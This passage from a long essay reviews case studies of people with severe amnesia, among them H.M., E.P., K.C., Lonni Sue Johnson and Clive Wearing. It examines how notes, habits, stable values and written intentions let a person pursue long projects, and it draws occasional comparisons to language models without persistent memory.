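A notebook can hold far more than a text alert, but the patient has to learn to consult it. In 1989 McKay Moore Sohlberg and Catherine Mateer published a three-stage behavioural method for training people to use memory books, and clinicians still teach the habit step by step. Bergquist advises giving many cues early in treatment and then withdrawing them, quickly for patients with mild impairments and gradually for those with severe ones. He also recommends practising on tasks from the patient's daily life. For severely impaired patients he suggests errorless learning, in which the teacher prevents wrong answers during training, because a patient who can't remember being corrected may learn the mistake along with the right answer.

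The aid itself can make the habit easier to learn. In *Memory Compensations*, a guide for clinicians, Judd advises making an aid's purpose so obvious that seeing it reminds the person of the goal. The aid should also be within reach, have a pen with it, and use words the patient understands. Judd also suggests considering colour-coding, which Angie used for her folders.

Even a densely amnesic patient can make progress with enough training. In *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory*, Kime, Lamb and Wilson describe their programme for a young woman who had become amnesic after status epilepticus, a prolonged epileptic seizure. She functioned better with external cues and increasingly applied the techniques to new situations by herself.

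This sort of learning can be narrow, though. A woman known as RR learned to use the calendar on a smartphone, then used it for everyday activities she hadn't been trained in. She was still doing well 18 months later. But when the researchers gave her a different phone without training her on it, she completed fewer tasks. She seems to have depended on habits that suited one brand of phone, whereas someone with a normal memory would probably find the new calendar in a few minutes.

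### Who manages, and with whose help

Wilson (1996) followed up memory-impaired patients several years after rehabilitation to find out what predicted their independence and use of aids. The predictors were age, the severity of the memory impairment, and whether the patient had other cognitive problems. J.C. and Angie were both young when they became amnesic. Their very severe memory impairments should have counted against them, but their other abilities were largely intact.

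Other cognitive problems plausibly matter because using notes takes skill. A patient has to decide what to record, phrase it so that it will make sense later, and act on it after reading it. In one study of text alerts, two participants with mild or moderate memory problems benefited, and three with more severe memory problems and poor executive skills did not. Those three had both problems, so the study can't show which was responsible. JA also had both but benefited, perhaps because Baldwin and Powell chose his aid so carefully.

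Executive skills are also hard to measure in someone with amnesia. The case report *Artery of Percheron infarction with persistent amnesia* describes a woman whose stroke had damaged both sides of her thalamus. She did poorly on executive tests, but the tests required her to learn from feedback, and the clinicians could not tell how much of her poor performance came from forgetting that feedback. So some patients who seem unable to use aids because of poor executive skills may instead be struggling because their memory is worse.

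Insight helps because people write things down when they expect to forget them. Angie was acutely aware of her limitations, and Duff and colleagues were impressed by how well she understood which of her memory abilities still worked. Lemonick's own description of her contradicts his claim that real patients, unlike the hero of *Memento*, don't know they are amnesic. Gopi and colleagues list metacognition, a person's knowledge of their own mental abilities, among the factors that affect rehabilitation outcomes. Insight isn't enough, though, since JA had it and still refused to use a diary. In earlier research, Baldwin found that an aid's fit with a person's way of life predicted its use better than injury-related factors or mistaken beliefs about memory did.

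Help from other people may matter as much as any of this. A woman known to researchers as patient 1846 became amnesic at 30, when status epilepticus deprived her brain of oxygen. Both her hippocampi have shrunk substantially. In tests over the next 18 years, her memory remained just as bad. She could recognise single items she had studied recently, provided their context didn't matter, but she could not form memories that connected one thing with another. Yet at 48 she was living a full and mostly independent life. The researchers considered such a good outcome rare and attributed it largely to her extensive network of family and friends.

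People can help a patient in ways a notebook can't. A husband can notice that his wife is about to leave for an appointment that was cancelled yesterday, even if nobody wrote the cancellation down. He can also tell her things she did not think to ask about. But he can only help with difficulties he knows about, and other people may overlook even severe amnesia. The woman with the thalamic stroke had such good social skills and basic attention that people found it extremely hard to tell how bad her memory was. Angie deliberately kept her memory problems from her colleagues, and so gave up much of the help they could have offered.

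Patient 1846 is a weaker counterexample than Angie to the claim that people without lasting new memories cannot pursue long-term goals. When she carried out a plan over several weeks, her husband or parents may have remembered it for her. Angie's family may have done the same at home, but at the office she had to arrange her own reminders.

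## H.M. and E.P.: habits, skills and feelings acquired without recollection

Angie must have checked her calendar out of habit, though she could not have remembered forming the habit. Other people with amnesia also keep changing after their injuries in ways they can't report. Two of the most closely studied are Henry Molaison (H.M.) and Eugene Pauly (E.P.).

### H.M.'s operation and what practice taught him

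Molaison had epilepsy that drugs could not control. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes in an experimental operation. The seizures became much rarer, but Molaison immediately developed severe, permanent anterograde amnesia. He also lost memories from up to 11 years before the operation. Nearly 100 researchers worked with him over the next half-century, and he did badly on almost every test of new learning, whether it involved words, faces, tunes or events.

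In 1962, the psychologist Brenda Milner reported the first clear exception. She asked H.M. to trace a line between the two outlines of a double-edged star while he could see the star, the pencil and his hand only in a mirror, which makes the hand go the wrong way at first. Over three days he became faster and made fewer errors, although he remembered nothing about the sessions and the task did not feel familiar.

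Milner had no healthy volunteers to compare H.M. with. Later researchers did, and found that he started out worse than healthy people on such tasks but improved steadily from day to day. He still had the mirror-drawing skill almost a year later. His poor start probably had little to do with memory, because an epilepsy drug had damaged his cerebellum, which helps control movement, and this made him slow at everything.

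Practice helped H.M. with some parts of a task and not others. In one experiment, he found his way through a maze by touch faster with each attempt but made as many wrong turns as before, so he had become better at moving through the maze without learning the route. He and another severely amnesic patient could not learn the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers had previously thought that people with amnesia could learn it as a skill.

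Both failures matter for long projects. Someone with H.M.'s memory might lay bricks more neatly by the end of a summer but still not know each morning which wall to build next.

### The facts H.M. picked up

In 1958 H.M. and his parents moved to a bungalow he had never seen before his operation. Eight years later, on a visit to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he drew an accurate floor plan of it from memory. He drew another in 1977, three years after leaving the house, and again put every room in the right place. He had presumably learned the layout by walking through the house thousands of times. But he needed a long time in a place to learn that he lived there, and when a researcher asked him in 1977 where he lived, he still gave the bungalow's address.

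He also knew a little about some public figures. In 2000 researchers showed him photographs of people who had been famous at some time between the 1920s and the 1980s. Of those from the 1960s onwards, he named only John F. Kennedy and Ronald Reagan without help. He believed Kennedy had been assassinated. He described Reagan as an actor and, when asked for more, said he thought Reagan had been president. The researchers then gave him initials or parts of names for the people he had missed. With these hints he named 18 out of 36, including Nelson Mandela and Margaret Thatcher, but he couldn't say when or why any of them had been famous.

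*Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* (MacKay, Johnson and Hadley, 2013) quotes a 1970 interview in which H.M. knew that Americans had gone to fight in Vietnam but could not give a date. The usual explanation is that patients like him learn a fact only after a huge number of repetitions, and television in those years mentioned the war constantly but rarely mentioned when it began.

MacKay and his co-authors think this explanation is incomplete. When asked later in the same interview what he and the interviewer had been discussing, H.M. mentioned Indochina, which had come up more than 100 seconds earlier. They report that he also recalled earlier topics several other times in the 1970 interviews, and they suggest that the surgeon left intact whatever H.M. needed to store topics of conversation. The Indochina answer is weak support by itself, because H.M. had just said that they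 had talked about "the war", and anyone could have inferred Indochina from that.

Other patients may keep different abilities. MacKay and colleagues also describe a man known as Mickey, who heard the answers to some trivia questions, such as where the first baseball game took place (Hoboken). Twenty minutes later he could answer the questions but couldn't recall when or where he had learned the answers.

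### H.M. did not live by notes

MacKay and colleagues write that other amnesic patients have used diaries and similar reminders, but that there is no evidence H.M. ever made or used any. He may still have written himself a note at some point, but so many researchers watched him for so long that one of them would probably have mentioned a system like Angie's.

MacKay and colleagues suggest that H.M. may have found notes hard to write and hard to understand afterwards, because of problems they found in his language. When he had to describe pictures using set words, he left out words and broke rules of grammar far more often than eight healthy people of his age, and he once called a man "her". However, other researchers tested his vocabulary and grammar and found them normal for someone of his age and education, except on tests of fluency, so the language problem behind this suggestion is disputed.

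His living arrangements offer a simpler explanation. H.M. lived with his parents, then with a relative who was a psychiatric nurse, and later had a caregiver. He had little need to write down an appointment if someone else in the house would remember it. He knew his memory was bad. When a researcher asked how he tried to remember things, he laughed and said he couldn't remember what he had tried.

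H.M. often coped within a conversation by building a sentence in stages, repeating a phrase and adding to it, as when he said "it's crowded" and then "too crowded to get on the bus". In the picture task he did this about six times as often as the healthy people. MacKay and colleagues think he repeated phrases deliberately to hold a new sentence together. This method can help someone finish a sentence, but not a task that continues into the next day.

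H.M.'s case therefore doesn't show whether notes can stand in for memory. He depended on other people, but nobody seems to have found out what he could have done with good notes and training in how to use them.

### E.P. learns to choose

Habit learning is the slow formation of a link between a situation and a response. It seems to depend on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that lie outside the medial temporal lobes. Habit learning is hard to study in most people because they tend to memorise whatever they can, so an experimenter can't easily tell a habit from a remembered fact. Someone with profound amnesia can't memorise the answers, which makes any remaining learning much easier to interpret.

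In the late 1990s researchers gave H.M. and another severely amnesic patient a task in which they repeatedly chose between two objects, one of which was always correct. Healthy people learned it quickly by memorising the correct objects. The two patients learned little or nothing, and the researchers concluded that people probably can't learn such a task by habit.

Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005), in *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave a task of this kind to E.P. and another patient over many sessions, and both gradually learned it. The University of California, San Diego, reported final scores of 95% and 100% when it announced the results. When asked how he knew which object to pick, one of the patients pointed to his head and said that "somehow or another the hand goes for it". The amount of practice may explain why these two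 succeeded where the earlier patients had failed.

However, the patients' performance collapsed when the researchers changed the format of the task. A person who knows as a fact that the blue cup is correct can point to it, name it, or pick it out of a pile, but E.P. could use what he had learned only in the original arrangement.

E.P. could walk around his neighbourhood without getting lost. Larry Squire, one of the three researchers, said the experiment helped to explain how. This is a reasonable guess, since a familiar corner could prompt the right turn just as a familiar pair of objects prompted the right choice, but the experiment did not test his walking. Angie had to turn round and drive home when she met a detour, and a closed road would probably have caused E.P. similar trouble if he knew his walk purely by habit.

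### Teaching routines to patients with Korsakoff syndrome

Therapists have tried to make practical use of this kind of learning. Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, review experiments with patients who have Korsakoff's, the disorder Natangelo compared with chatbots. Patients showed some learning of skills or procedures in every study, though often less than healthy people did. Most of the studies were small, and many of the patients also had poor executive skills.

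In one experiment by Oudman and several of the same colleagues, 16 patients learned to use a washing machine, half by trial and error and half with errorless training. The two groups did equally well over eight sessions, but after four weeks without practice, the errorless group was ahead. When the researchers then changed the layout of the room, that group's performance got worse. Oudman and colleagues warn that errorless training tends to produce "fixed patterns of behavior" that are hard to change.

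Fixed patterns can be complex. Another team taught a patient a method for squaring two-digit numbers, and over seven days he learned to apply it as quickly as seven healthy people. Yet he could not describe the method, and he could not handle numbers that needed an exception to the usual steps. The team thought that each step had come to trigger the next directly. If so, he had no overall view of the calculation to help him work out what to do with an unusual number.

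Patients do much better on some tasks than others, and one likely reason is that some tasks show them more clearly what to do next. When a light comes on above a key, the patient only has to press that key. At a junction in a maze, nothing shows which turn is right until the patient has tried one. In one such maze, patients with Korsakoff syndrome cut their time from about 80 seconds to about 40 over the first five attempts. They then stopped improving, while the other participants kept getting faster over the next 30. H.M.'s wrong turns fit this explanation.

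### What a habit can do for a goal

A trained patient can get her clothes clean by habit without the habit including that goal, though it would be natural to say that clean clothes were her goal. The habit consists of responses to the basket, the powder drawer and the buttons, and she can finish the whole job as long as each of these is where it used to be. If the machine breaks down, she has no habitual response to the problem.

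She might still get the clothes clean. She can see that they are dirty, she knows from before her illness what washing is for, and she may think of using the sink. If she does, she is pursuing a goal, because she has changed her actions to suit the circumstances. But she is relying on her reasoning and old knowledge, and the new habit has only brought her to the place where she needs them. A patient with poor planning as well as amnesia might keep pressing the button.

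The most useful habits for a long project are therefore those that can stay the same while the project changes, such as looking in a notebook at breakfast. The patient does the same thing every day, so slow learning is enough. The notebook holds whatever has changed since yesterday, which a habit can't, and the habit gets the patient to open it.

Patients with Korsakoff syndrome rarely get this far by themselves. Staff prompted one man to attend his therapy groups until he came 80% of the time. With an electronic diary, he later reached full attendance, although the further gain was too small to rule out chance. Another patient learned over 25 weeks to use notes, schedules and a calendar, but he had two caregivers with him all day. Oudman and colleagues conclude from such cases that patients still need help from a relative or therapist even when an aid works well. J.C. and Angie, whose other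 abilities were largely intact, are much better evidence about what notes can do.

### How quickly J.C. learned without knowing it

J.C. also took part in an experiment on unconscious learning. Dienes and colleagues had him guess whether a square would appear on the left or the right of a screen, 300 times a day on 18 days. The order was random, so learning couldn't improve his guesses, but people can't help forming expectations from what has just happened. The researchers measured how strongly each guess depended on where the square had been in each of the previous ten trials.

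The results show how far a single event shifts a person's expectations, which the researchers call the learning rate. In the simplest models, the learner moves the old expectation a fraction of the way towards the latest event. If the fraction is one half, the latest event makes up half of the new expectation, the event before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth, so an event has almost no effect after ten trials. If the fraction is one tenth, the latest event counts for 10% and the one before it for 9%, and much older events still have some effect.

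Compared with those of 50 healthy people, J.C.'s guesses suggested a high learning rate, with recent trials influencing them strongly and distant ones weakly. Some theorists had proposed the opposite, that people with amnesia learn at an unusually low rate, which would let them refine a skill over hundreds of attempts but not store a single event.

Dienes and his co-authors conclude that people with amnesia can learn quickly, but J.C. was only one patient, and people may adjust how fast they learn to suit the task. The effects were also small. When the healthy volunteers believed they were purely guessing, the correlation between their guesses and the square's last two positions averaged only 0.07, where 1 would mean that those positions completely determined the guess.

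This type of learning would be of little use in a long project, because later trials would soon displace whatever J.C. learned from an earlier one. It can hardly explain how he kept improving his memory aids for ten years.

Some other forms of unconscious learning are impaired along with conscious memory. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* summarises earlier studies in which medial temporal lobe damage disrupted learning of more complicated sequences, where the next event cannot be predicted from the previous one alone.

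### Feelings that outlast the memory of their cause

Emotions can also outlast a patient's memory of the event that caused them. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied people with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus on both sides. According to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*, the five patients watched sad film clips on one day, including the funeral in *Steel Magnolias*, and funny ones on another. The researchers asked how the patients felt before the clips, immediately afterwards, and 20 to 30 minutes later. They also tested what the patients remembered five to ten minutes after the clips ended.

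The patients remembered few details or none, but they were still sad or happy at the last check. According to Memory Key, a digest of memory research, healthy people who saw the same clips stayed happy for about as long, but their sadness wore off sooner. The digest raises the possibility that forgetting an unhappy event prolongs its effects. This may be because remembering that the event was only a film helps a person cheer up.

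The patients' sadness might also last longer because they have become more emotional since their illness, whatever they remember. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on brain damage, reports that patients with hippocampal damage and their close relatives rated the patients as more emotional and more socially anxious than before the illness. With only five patients, it would be hard to separate the two explanations.

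Some of the same researchers later got similar results with people who had Alzheimer's disease. Discover's *The memory fades the emotion remains* reports that four of these patients could not recall any details of the sad clips. All four still felt sad after the memory test, and three said they still did 30 minutes later.

Half an hour is short compared with a project that takes weeks, but an old anecdote suggests that a bad experience can affect behaviour for longer. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that the psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient while shaking her hand. She was later reluctant to shake his hand, though she did not recall the incident. Unlike E.P., who practised over many sessions, she had learned from a single event, and what she learned changed a later decision. But this is one patient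 from about a century ago, and the damage to her hippocampus is only presumed.

Feelings like these can serve a person's goals, such as by keeping her away from someone who hurts her. But they are a crude guide, because she cannot recall the reason for them. Claparède's patient could not judge whether he still had the pin. Angie thought of one colleague as a backstabber but could not recall what he had done, so she could not reconsider whether it had been so bad. A patient may also turn down an outing because he is miserable, when the only cause is a sad film he watched 20 minutes ago.

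### Why these patients are not memoryless

Someone who believes that goals require memory can fairly object that all of these people had some memory. After his operation H.M. learned to draw in a mirror and to find his way around a new house. E.P. learned which objects to choose, and Claparède's patient became wary of a handshake. They also kept much of what they had known before their amnesia. H.M. was still courteous and fond of a joke, and he said he was glad that what doctors had learned from him had helped other people. So even if an amnesic patient finishes a long project, that doesn't show that a system with no memory could do so.

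This objection is correct, so the patients' cases can't be used to refute the claim that pursuing a goal over weeks requires some lasting change in whoever pursues it. They can still be used to refute the narrower claim that it requires lasting memories of recent events, provided that the patients' remaining ability to learn doesn't explain their success.

E.P.'s walks do not meet this condition. If habit brought him home, he was relying on a form of memory that his illness had spared, so his walks do not show what a person can do without memory. H.M. is also a poor counterexample, because he is not known to have managed any long project of his own.

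Angie's success at work holds up much better, and remains good evidence that a person can manage changing projects without lasting memories of the day before. In the imagined staff meeting, she had to find out that Paul still owed her three passages and would deliver them on Friday. She could not have learned this as a habit, because it happened only once and would be out of date a week later. If she had learned it as slowly as H.M. learned the layout of his house, the test would have been published long before she knew. A feeling might at most have made her a little impatient with Paul. She had to get the information from her folder.

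However, the folder was useful only because she opened it, and she probably relied on a habit formed since the crash to do that. Any conclusion about AI drawn from her case has to account for the habit as well as the folder, because a language model in use forms no new habits from one session to the next.

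## K.C. and Lonni Sue Johnson: character and choice without remembered episodes

Character might bring someone back to a goal without a note or a trained habit. A woman who can't bear an untidy garden may weed it every morning, whether or not she remembers deciding to restore it. If character can do this reliably, a system with no record of yesterday could continue a long project as long as its preferences stayed the same. A language model's might, since its weights stay fixed. Two patients help test the idea. K.C. (Kent Cochrane), a Canadian, lost his memory of every event in his life but kept much of his factual knowledge. Lonni Sue Johnson, an artist who had drawn covers for *The New Yorker*, worked intently on making puzzles although she could not remember what had happened more than a few minutes earlier.

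### Two accounts of a long project

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intending to do something is different from wanting to do it. Someone who merely wants to visit Rome may weigh it against Lisbon each time the subject comes up. Once she intends to go to Rome in June, she has settled the matter and won't reopen it without a good reason. She starts working out the means, such as booking a flight, and declines invitations that clash with the trip. But the intention can control what she does in June only if she still has it by then, or has something else that guides her in the same way.

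On the other account, she needs to keep only her values. She looks at the situation afresh each time and makes the same choice because she cares about the same things. The painter who picks up a brush whenever she sees a shabby wall is an example.

Stable values are less useful when a choice could reasonably go either way. Suppose a man likes blue and green tiles equally. Without an intention to use one color, he may order blue on Monday and green on Tuesday. Once blue tiles cover half the wall, though, he can see which color he has been using, and his dislike of a mismatched bathroom is enough to keep him ordering blue without a stored decision.

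Stable values also give little protection against temptation. Psychologists often model the present value of a delayed reward as

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. Take someone whose k is 1 when D is in months, and offer her either $60 on a certain day or $100 a month after that. Five months ahead, the $60 is worth 60/6 = $10 to her and the $100 is worth 100/7, or about $14, so she prefers the $100. When the day comes, the $60 is worth its full value and the $100 is worth only $50, so she takes the $60. Her k has not changed. An intention formed five months earlier might have held her to the larger sum, but with stable values alone she would give in every time.

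### K.C. before and after his accident

In 1981, when K.C. was 30, a motorcycle accident destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and damaged many other parts of his brain. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) reports that his IQ was 99 when he was reassessed in 2003, but that his score for recalling stories after a delay was in the lowest 1%.

K.C. could not relive any event from his life, but he knew that he had graduated from high school and visited New Orleans, and that his brother had died. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in which he placed 15 events from his life before the accident on a timeline. He put 10 in the right order, and he did not know about four of the other five. He placed the events too close together and too near the present, perhaps because he thought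 he was about ten years younger than he was.

K.C.'s character did change. Rosenbaum and Moscovitch write that family and friends remembered him in his youth as carefree, boisterous and "the ringleader in mischief". He worked as a roadie for rock bands, drank, and was sometimes reckless on motorcycles. After the accident he was calm and content. Davidson and colleagues found him polite and friendly but reserved, and he rarely started a conversation.

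K.C.'s personality change is a serious problem for the claim that amnesia leaves character alone. It is less of a problem for the idea that character can sustain a goal, because the change came with the injury and his quieter personality then seems to have lasted for decades. A project he took up after 1981 could in principle have relied on that personality, but an earlier plan to spend his life on the road with bands might not have survived.

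K.C.'s memory loss may not have caused the change, since his brain damage was so widespread. D.A., who became amnesic after encephalitis in 1993, stayed gregarious and kept a keen sense of humour. Craver and colleagues say no study has documented an "amnesic" temperament. But relatives of five other patients reported changes in a questionnaire for *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*. The largest change was that the patients became easily overwhelmed, followed by depending more on others, though the ratings varied a lot. Someone who is easily overwhelmed may abandon a project she still cares about.

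### What patients know about their own character

In 1993 Endel Tulving, the psychologist who introduced the term "episodic memory", published a study of how K.C. judged his own traits. Researchers judge the accuracy of such ratings by comparing them with ratings from someone who knows the patient well. K.C. had been a daredevil before his accident and became quiet after it. He accurately described his later personality, although he could not recall any occasion since the accident when he had behaved quietly.

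One explanation is that people update a general summary of themselves as events happen, so they don't need to recall the events later. K.C. may also have judged partly by how he felt while answering, such as whether he felt calm.

*Who Are You?* found a different result in seven other patients with medial temporal damage. The patients rated themselves repeatedly over a year on the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. Their ratings were stable but differed from their caregivers' ratings of them. The gap shrank when the caregivers rated the patients as they were before their injuries, so the patients' views of themselves seemed to be out of date. This result deserves more weight than the one from K.C. alone, though the caregivers had to judge the earlier personalities from memory.

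An outdated self-image could disrupt a plan. A man who still thinks of himself as outgoing might agree to run a club's social events and then find that he hardly speaks to anyone. But a person's values can guide what he does even if he describes them badly. The seven patients' steady ratings give only indirect support to the idea that character can keep a person working toward a goal, because they measured how the patients saw themselves rather than how they behaved.

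### Money now or money later

Choices between sooner and later rewards are a more direct test of what a patient values. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012), in *Future decision‐making without episodic mental time travel*, gave K.C. such choices when he was 58. Researchers use these tasks to find the immediate sum that a person finds as attractive as a larger delayed one. For example, if someone finds $70 today as attractive as $100 in a year, the delay has reduced the value of the $100 by 30%.

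K.C. and 18 healthy people chose between immediate sums and delayed rewards of $100 and $2,000, at delays of up to ten years. The delayed rewards lost value for K.C. at a rate within the healthy range, and he was as consistent as the other participants. His choices did not fit someone who lived only in the present, who should take small immediate sums over much larger delayed ones, or someone to whom time meant nothing, who should always choose the larger sum. Yet he could not imagine how he would use the money or give a reason for his choices.

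Three other patients, including D.A., also made choices like those of healthy people. *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) found that patients with impaired memory and imagination also showed normal sensitivity to risk. K.C.'s stated attitudes matched his choices. On a questionnaire about time, he scored in the bottom 1% for living for present pleasure, and his score for orientation towards the future was among his highest.

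K.C. even showed a common inconsistency in choosing between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. If both chances are divided by four, to 25% for $3,000 and 20% for $4,000, many people switch to the larger prize. This violates standard decision theory, because the relative odds are the same. Such switches belong to a family of results known as the Allais paradox. One explanation is that people foresee how much they would regret giving up a sure thing. Craver, Cova and colleagues, in *An Allais Paradox Without Mental Time Travel*, reasoned that if so, someone who can't imagine future experiences should not show the paradox, but K.C. was as susceptible to it as healthy people. Perhaps he was sensitive to regret without being able to picture it. The result is equally compatible with regret having little to do with the paradox, so it is only weak evidence about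 K.C.'s sense of the future.

Craver and colleagues use these findings to argue that patients like K.C. are not stuck in time. They think other writers have gone from claiming that K.C. could not relive his past or picture his future to the much larger claim that he had no sense of time. Their argument against the larger claim is convincing. In conversation, K.C. defined the future as "Events that haven't happened yet" and said that he could change it by doing different things, and he knew that nobody can undo a murder.

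The money task is weaker evidence that K.C. could have seen a project through. An experimenter presented both options, and he could choose within seconds. Normal choices in one sitting also don't show that he would have chosen the same way a month later. The choices in such tasks are usually hypothetical, too. Patt (2023) compared a hypothetical task with one in which patients with hippocampal amnesia actually waited for real rewards. Hippocampal damage affected choices only when the waiting was real. This may explain a disagreement with research on animals. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* notes that rats with hippocampal damage discount delayed rewards more steeply. A long project involves a lot of real waiting, so Patt's result is a good reason not to rely too heavily on K.C.'s answers.

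Imagining the future makes healthy people more willing to wait for money, but researchers disagree about whether it does the same for patients with amnesia. *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting* compared six patients with 20 healthy people and found that reminders of events in their own futures could shift patients' choices. However, *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes another study in which imagining how they would spend the money made healthy people more willing to wait but did not change patients' choices. The different prompts may explain the conflicting results, since a patient might find it easier to think about a known event, such as a sister's wedding, than to invent a use for $100.

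### When values are not enough

To act on a value, a person has to know which action serves it, and patients with amnesia often can't learn this. In the Iowa Gambling Test, players draw cards from several decks and learn which ones pay best in the long run. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with hippocampal damage did not come to prefer any deck, even with no delay between draws. They presumably wanted to win as much as anyone. Recklessness is not an obvious explanation either, since Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, found neither trait in a person with episodic amnesia. More practice might have helped, as it helped E.P. to form habits, but few decisions in life recur hundreds of times in the same form.

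Patients also have trouble imagining what could happen next. When Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day, K.C. thought for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "Blank, I guess", and compared it to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold him up. H.M. usually answered the same question with "Whatever's beneficial", which expresses a sensible value but doesn't help with planning the day.

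*The Missing Link Between Memory and Reinforcement Learning* cites an influential 2007 study by Demis Hassabis and others as evidence that patients with hippocampal damage can't usefully simulate situations they have not experienced. Craver and colleagues point out that the difficulty is largely in constructing scenes, whether or not they are set in the future. This would explain how K.C. could choose sensibly between sums of money but not describe his next day. YFile, York University's news site, reports that patients do much better at decisions about the future when the task doesn't require a narrative.

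The impairment may also be milder than it appears in the usual tests, where patients often have to imagine an event connected with a single word. Kwan found that people with mild to moderate amnesia did appreciably better with specific cues drawn from their own lives. A diary entry such as "lunch with Anna at the pier" might therefore help a patient picture the day as well as remind her of the appointment.

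Open-ended problems, such as Angie's search for new friends, are harder. Davidson and colleagues cite Sheldon and others (2011) for the view that episodic memory helps people solve social problems. Morris Moscovitch, a psychologist who studied K.C., told Lemonick that people who imagine situations more richly also tend to solve such problems better. A man who wants to make up with his partner after a quarrel can try out an apology in his head and change it before he speaks. If he can't do that, he may not know how to begin, even if he still loves her.

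K.C.'s social life was correspondingly narrow. His mother told Davidson and colleagues that he had made no new close friends in the three decades since his accident. Healthy men of a similar age had made about five on average over the same period, though they varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. He had five close relationships, which was within the normal range, but four were with family members. He had once volunteered at a library, and he still swam and played pool each week through a programme for people with brain injuries. He evidently took part readily in activities that other people organised.

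H.C., one of the patients who made normal choices about money, never developed normal episodic memory. Lack of oxygen probably damaged her hippocampus when she was a week old. Yet by the age of 23 she had finished high school, completed a year of community college and become engaged. Her semantic memory is normal, so she could learn what her courses were about and whom she was going to marry. Schools also provide structure through timetables and teachers. Her success is good evidence that someone can complete a project lasting years without remembering its episodes, but she always had lasting records of facts.

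### Lonni Sue Johnson's puzzles and schedule

Johnson's amnesia followed encephalitis, which severely damaged her hippocampus. Lemonick describes her puzzle-making as a self-assigned "job" at which she worked with great focus and joy. She could still draw, write and play word games, so the work used abilities she had before her illness. It also suited her memory, because a puzzle-maker can see what is missing from a half-finished puzzle, and if she loves making puzzles, she doesn't need to remember why she began this one.

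Lemonick doesn't say how many puzzles Johnson finished, or whether she ever planned a set of them. A person can make a new puzzle every day for years without a plan that lasts longer than a day. To produce a book of 50 puzzles, each harder than the last, she would need a way to know which ones she had already made.

Johnson started to rely on a schedule once she was absorbed in the puzzles, because she needed to know when a meal or a doctor's visit would interrupt her. She carried it everywhere and checked it several times an hour, ticking off what she had done and adding new items as she learned of them. K.C.'s mind went blank when Tulving asked him about the next day, but Johnson would say, "I have to check my schedule."

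She did this while insisting that her memory was "pretty good". Angie's awareness of her amnesia helps explain why she took so many notes, but Johnson used an aid to protect her time for puzzles. For patients who deny having a memory problem, a clinician could choose an aid that helps them do something they enjoy.

Johnson could not live independently, however. Lemonick writes that she could devise strategies for only the simplest problems and had trouble making decisions. He describes her wavering between dinner and attending to her dying mother. She may have hesitated because she couldn't keep in mind how ill her mother was, or couldn't imagine how she would feel if she missed the chance to be with her, and not because she cared about the two equally. Encephalitis can also damage brain areas needed for decisions, so memory loss may not fully explain her difficulty. Lemonick is a journalist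 who knew the family, and his account isn't enough to separate these causes.

### Which account the patients fit

Johnson's puzzles fit the stable-values account well. She enjoyed making them, and she could see from the unfinished work how to continue. K.C.'s choices about money fit it too, but an experimenter had to ask the questions. His case suggests that a person can keep his values through amnesia and still not start things on his own. He rarely began even a conversation, and nobody has described a long project of his own that would show whether his patience made a difference outside the laboratory.

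Bratman's account of intention fits whatever depends on a date or an earlier decision, as long as an intention can exist on paper. Johnson could learn from her schedule, but not from her love of puzzles, that she had a doctor's appointment at three. The schedule worked much like an intention because she could plan her work around the appointment without deciding again whether to go. Angie's folders did the same for whole projects, though she still relied on her own values and judgement when something went wrong.

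A written intention is still weaker than one that a person has kept in mind. When Angie opens a folder, she learns that she made a decision and must then choose to follow it. Usually she will, because she had the same values when she wrote the note and knew more about the matter then. The woman who could have $100 by waiting another month is in a harder position. A written reminder to wait will help only if she gives it more weight than the $60 she could take now.

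## Clive Wearing, Otto and Leonard Shelby: when a note is trusted

A note can also fail because its reader doesn't believe it. Clive Wearing, an English musician with one of the most severe cases of amnesia on record, wrote in his diary for years that he had just woken up. He did not accept his own earlier entries, which said much the same thing. By contrast, "The Extended Mind", a philosophy paper, describes an invented man named Otto who trusts his notebook so completely that the paper counts it as part of his mind. Leonard Shelby, the hero of *Memento*, trusts his notes just as much, and a false one leads him to kill a man.

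### A diary that its writer did not believe

Wearing was a conductor, keyboard player and scholar of early music. In 1985, when he was 46, encephalitis caused by the herpes simplex virus left him amnesic. Barbara Wilson, the psychologist who ran the NeuroPage trial, and two colleagues reported in a 1995 case study that he had lost factual knowledge as well as memories of events. He was therefore worse off than K.C., who could still state many facts about his own life. Oliver Sacks (2007), a neurologist who met Wearing, writes that he had lost virtually his entire past, though he told Sacks that he remembered German flying bombs falling on Birmingham during the Second World War.

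Wearing could still hold a conversation, write and tell the time. He could also play the piano and conduct, which he had practised for decades before his illness.

*Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) quotes from Clive Wearing's diary, where he repeatedly wrote entries like "I am now awake, I do live". According to Sacks, he put the time beside his entries and crossed out or contradicted earlier ones.

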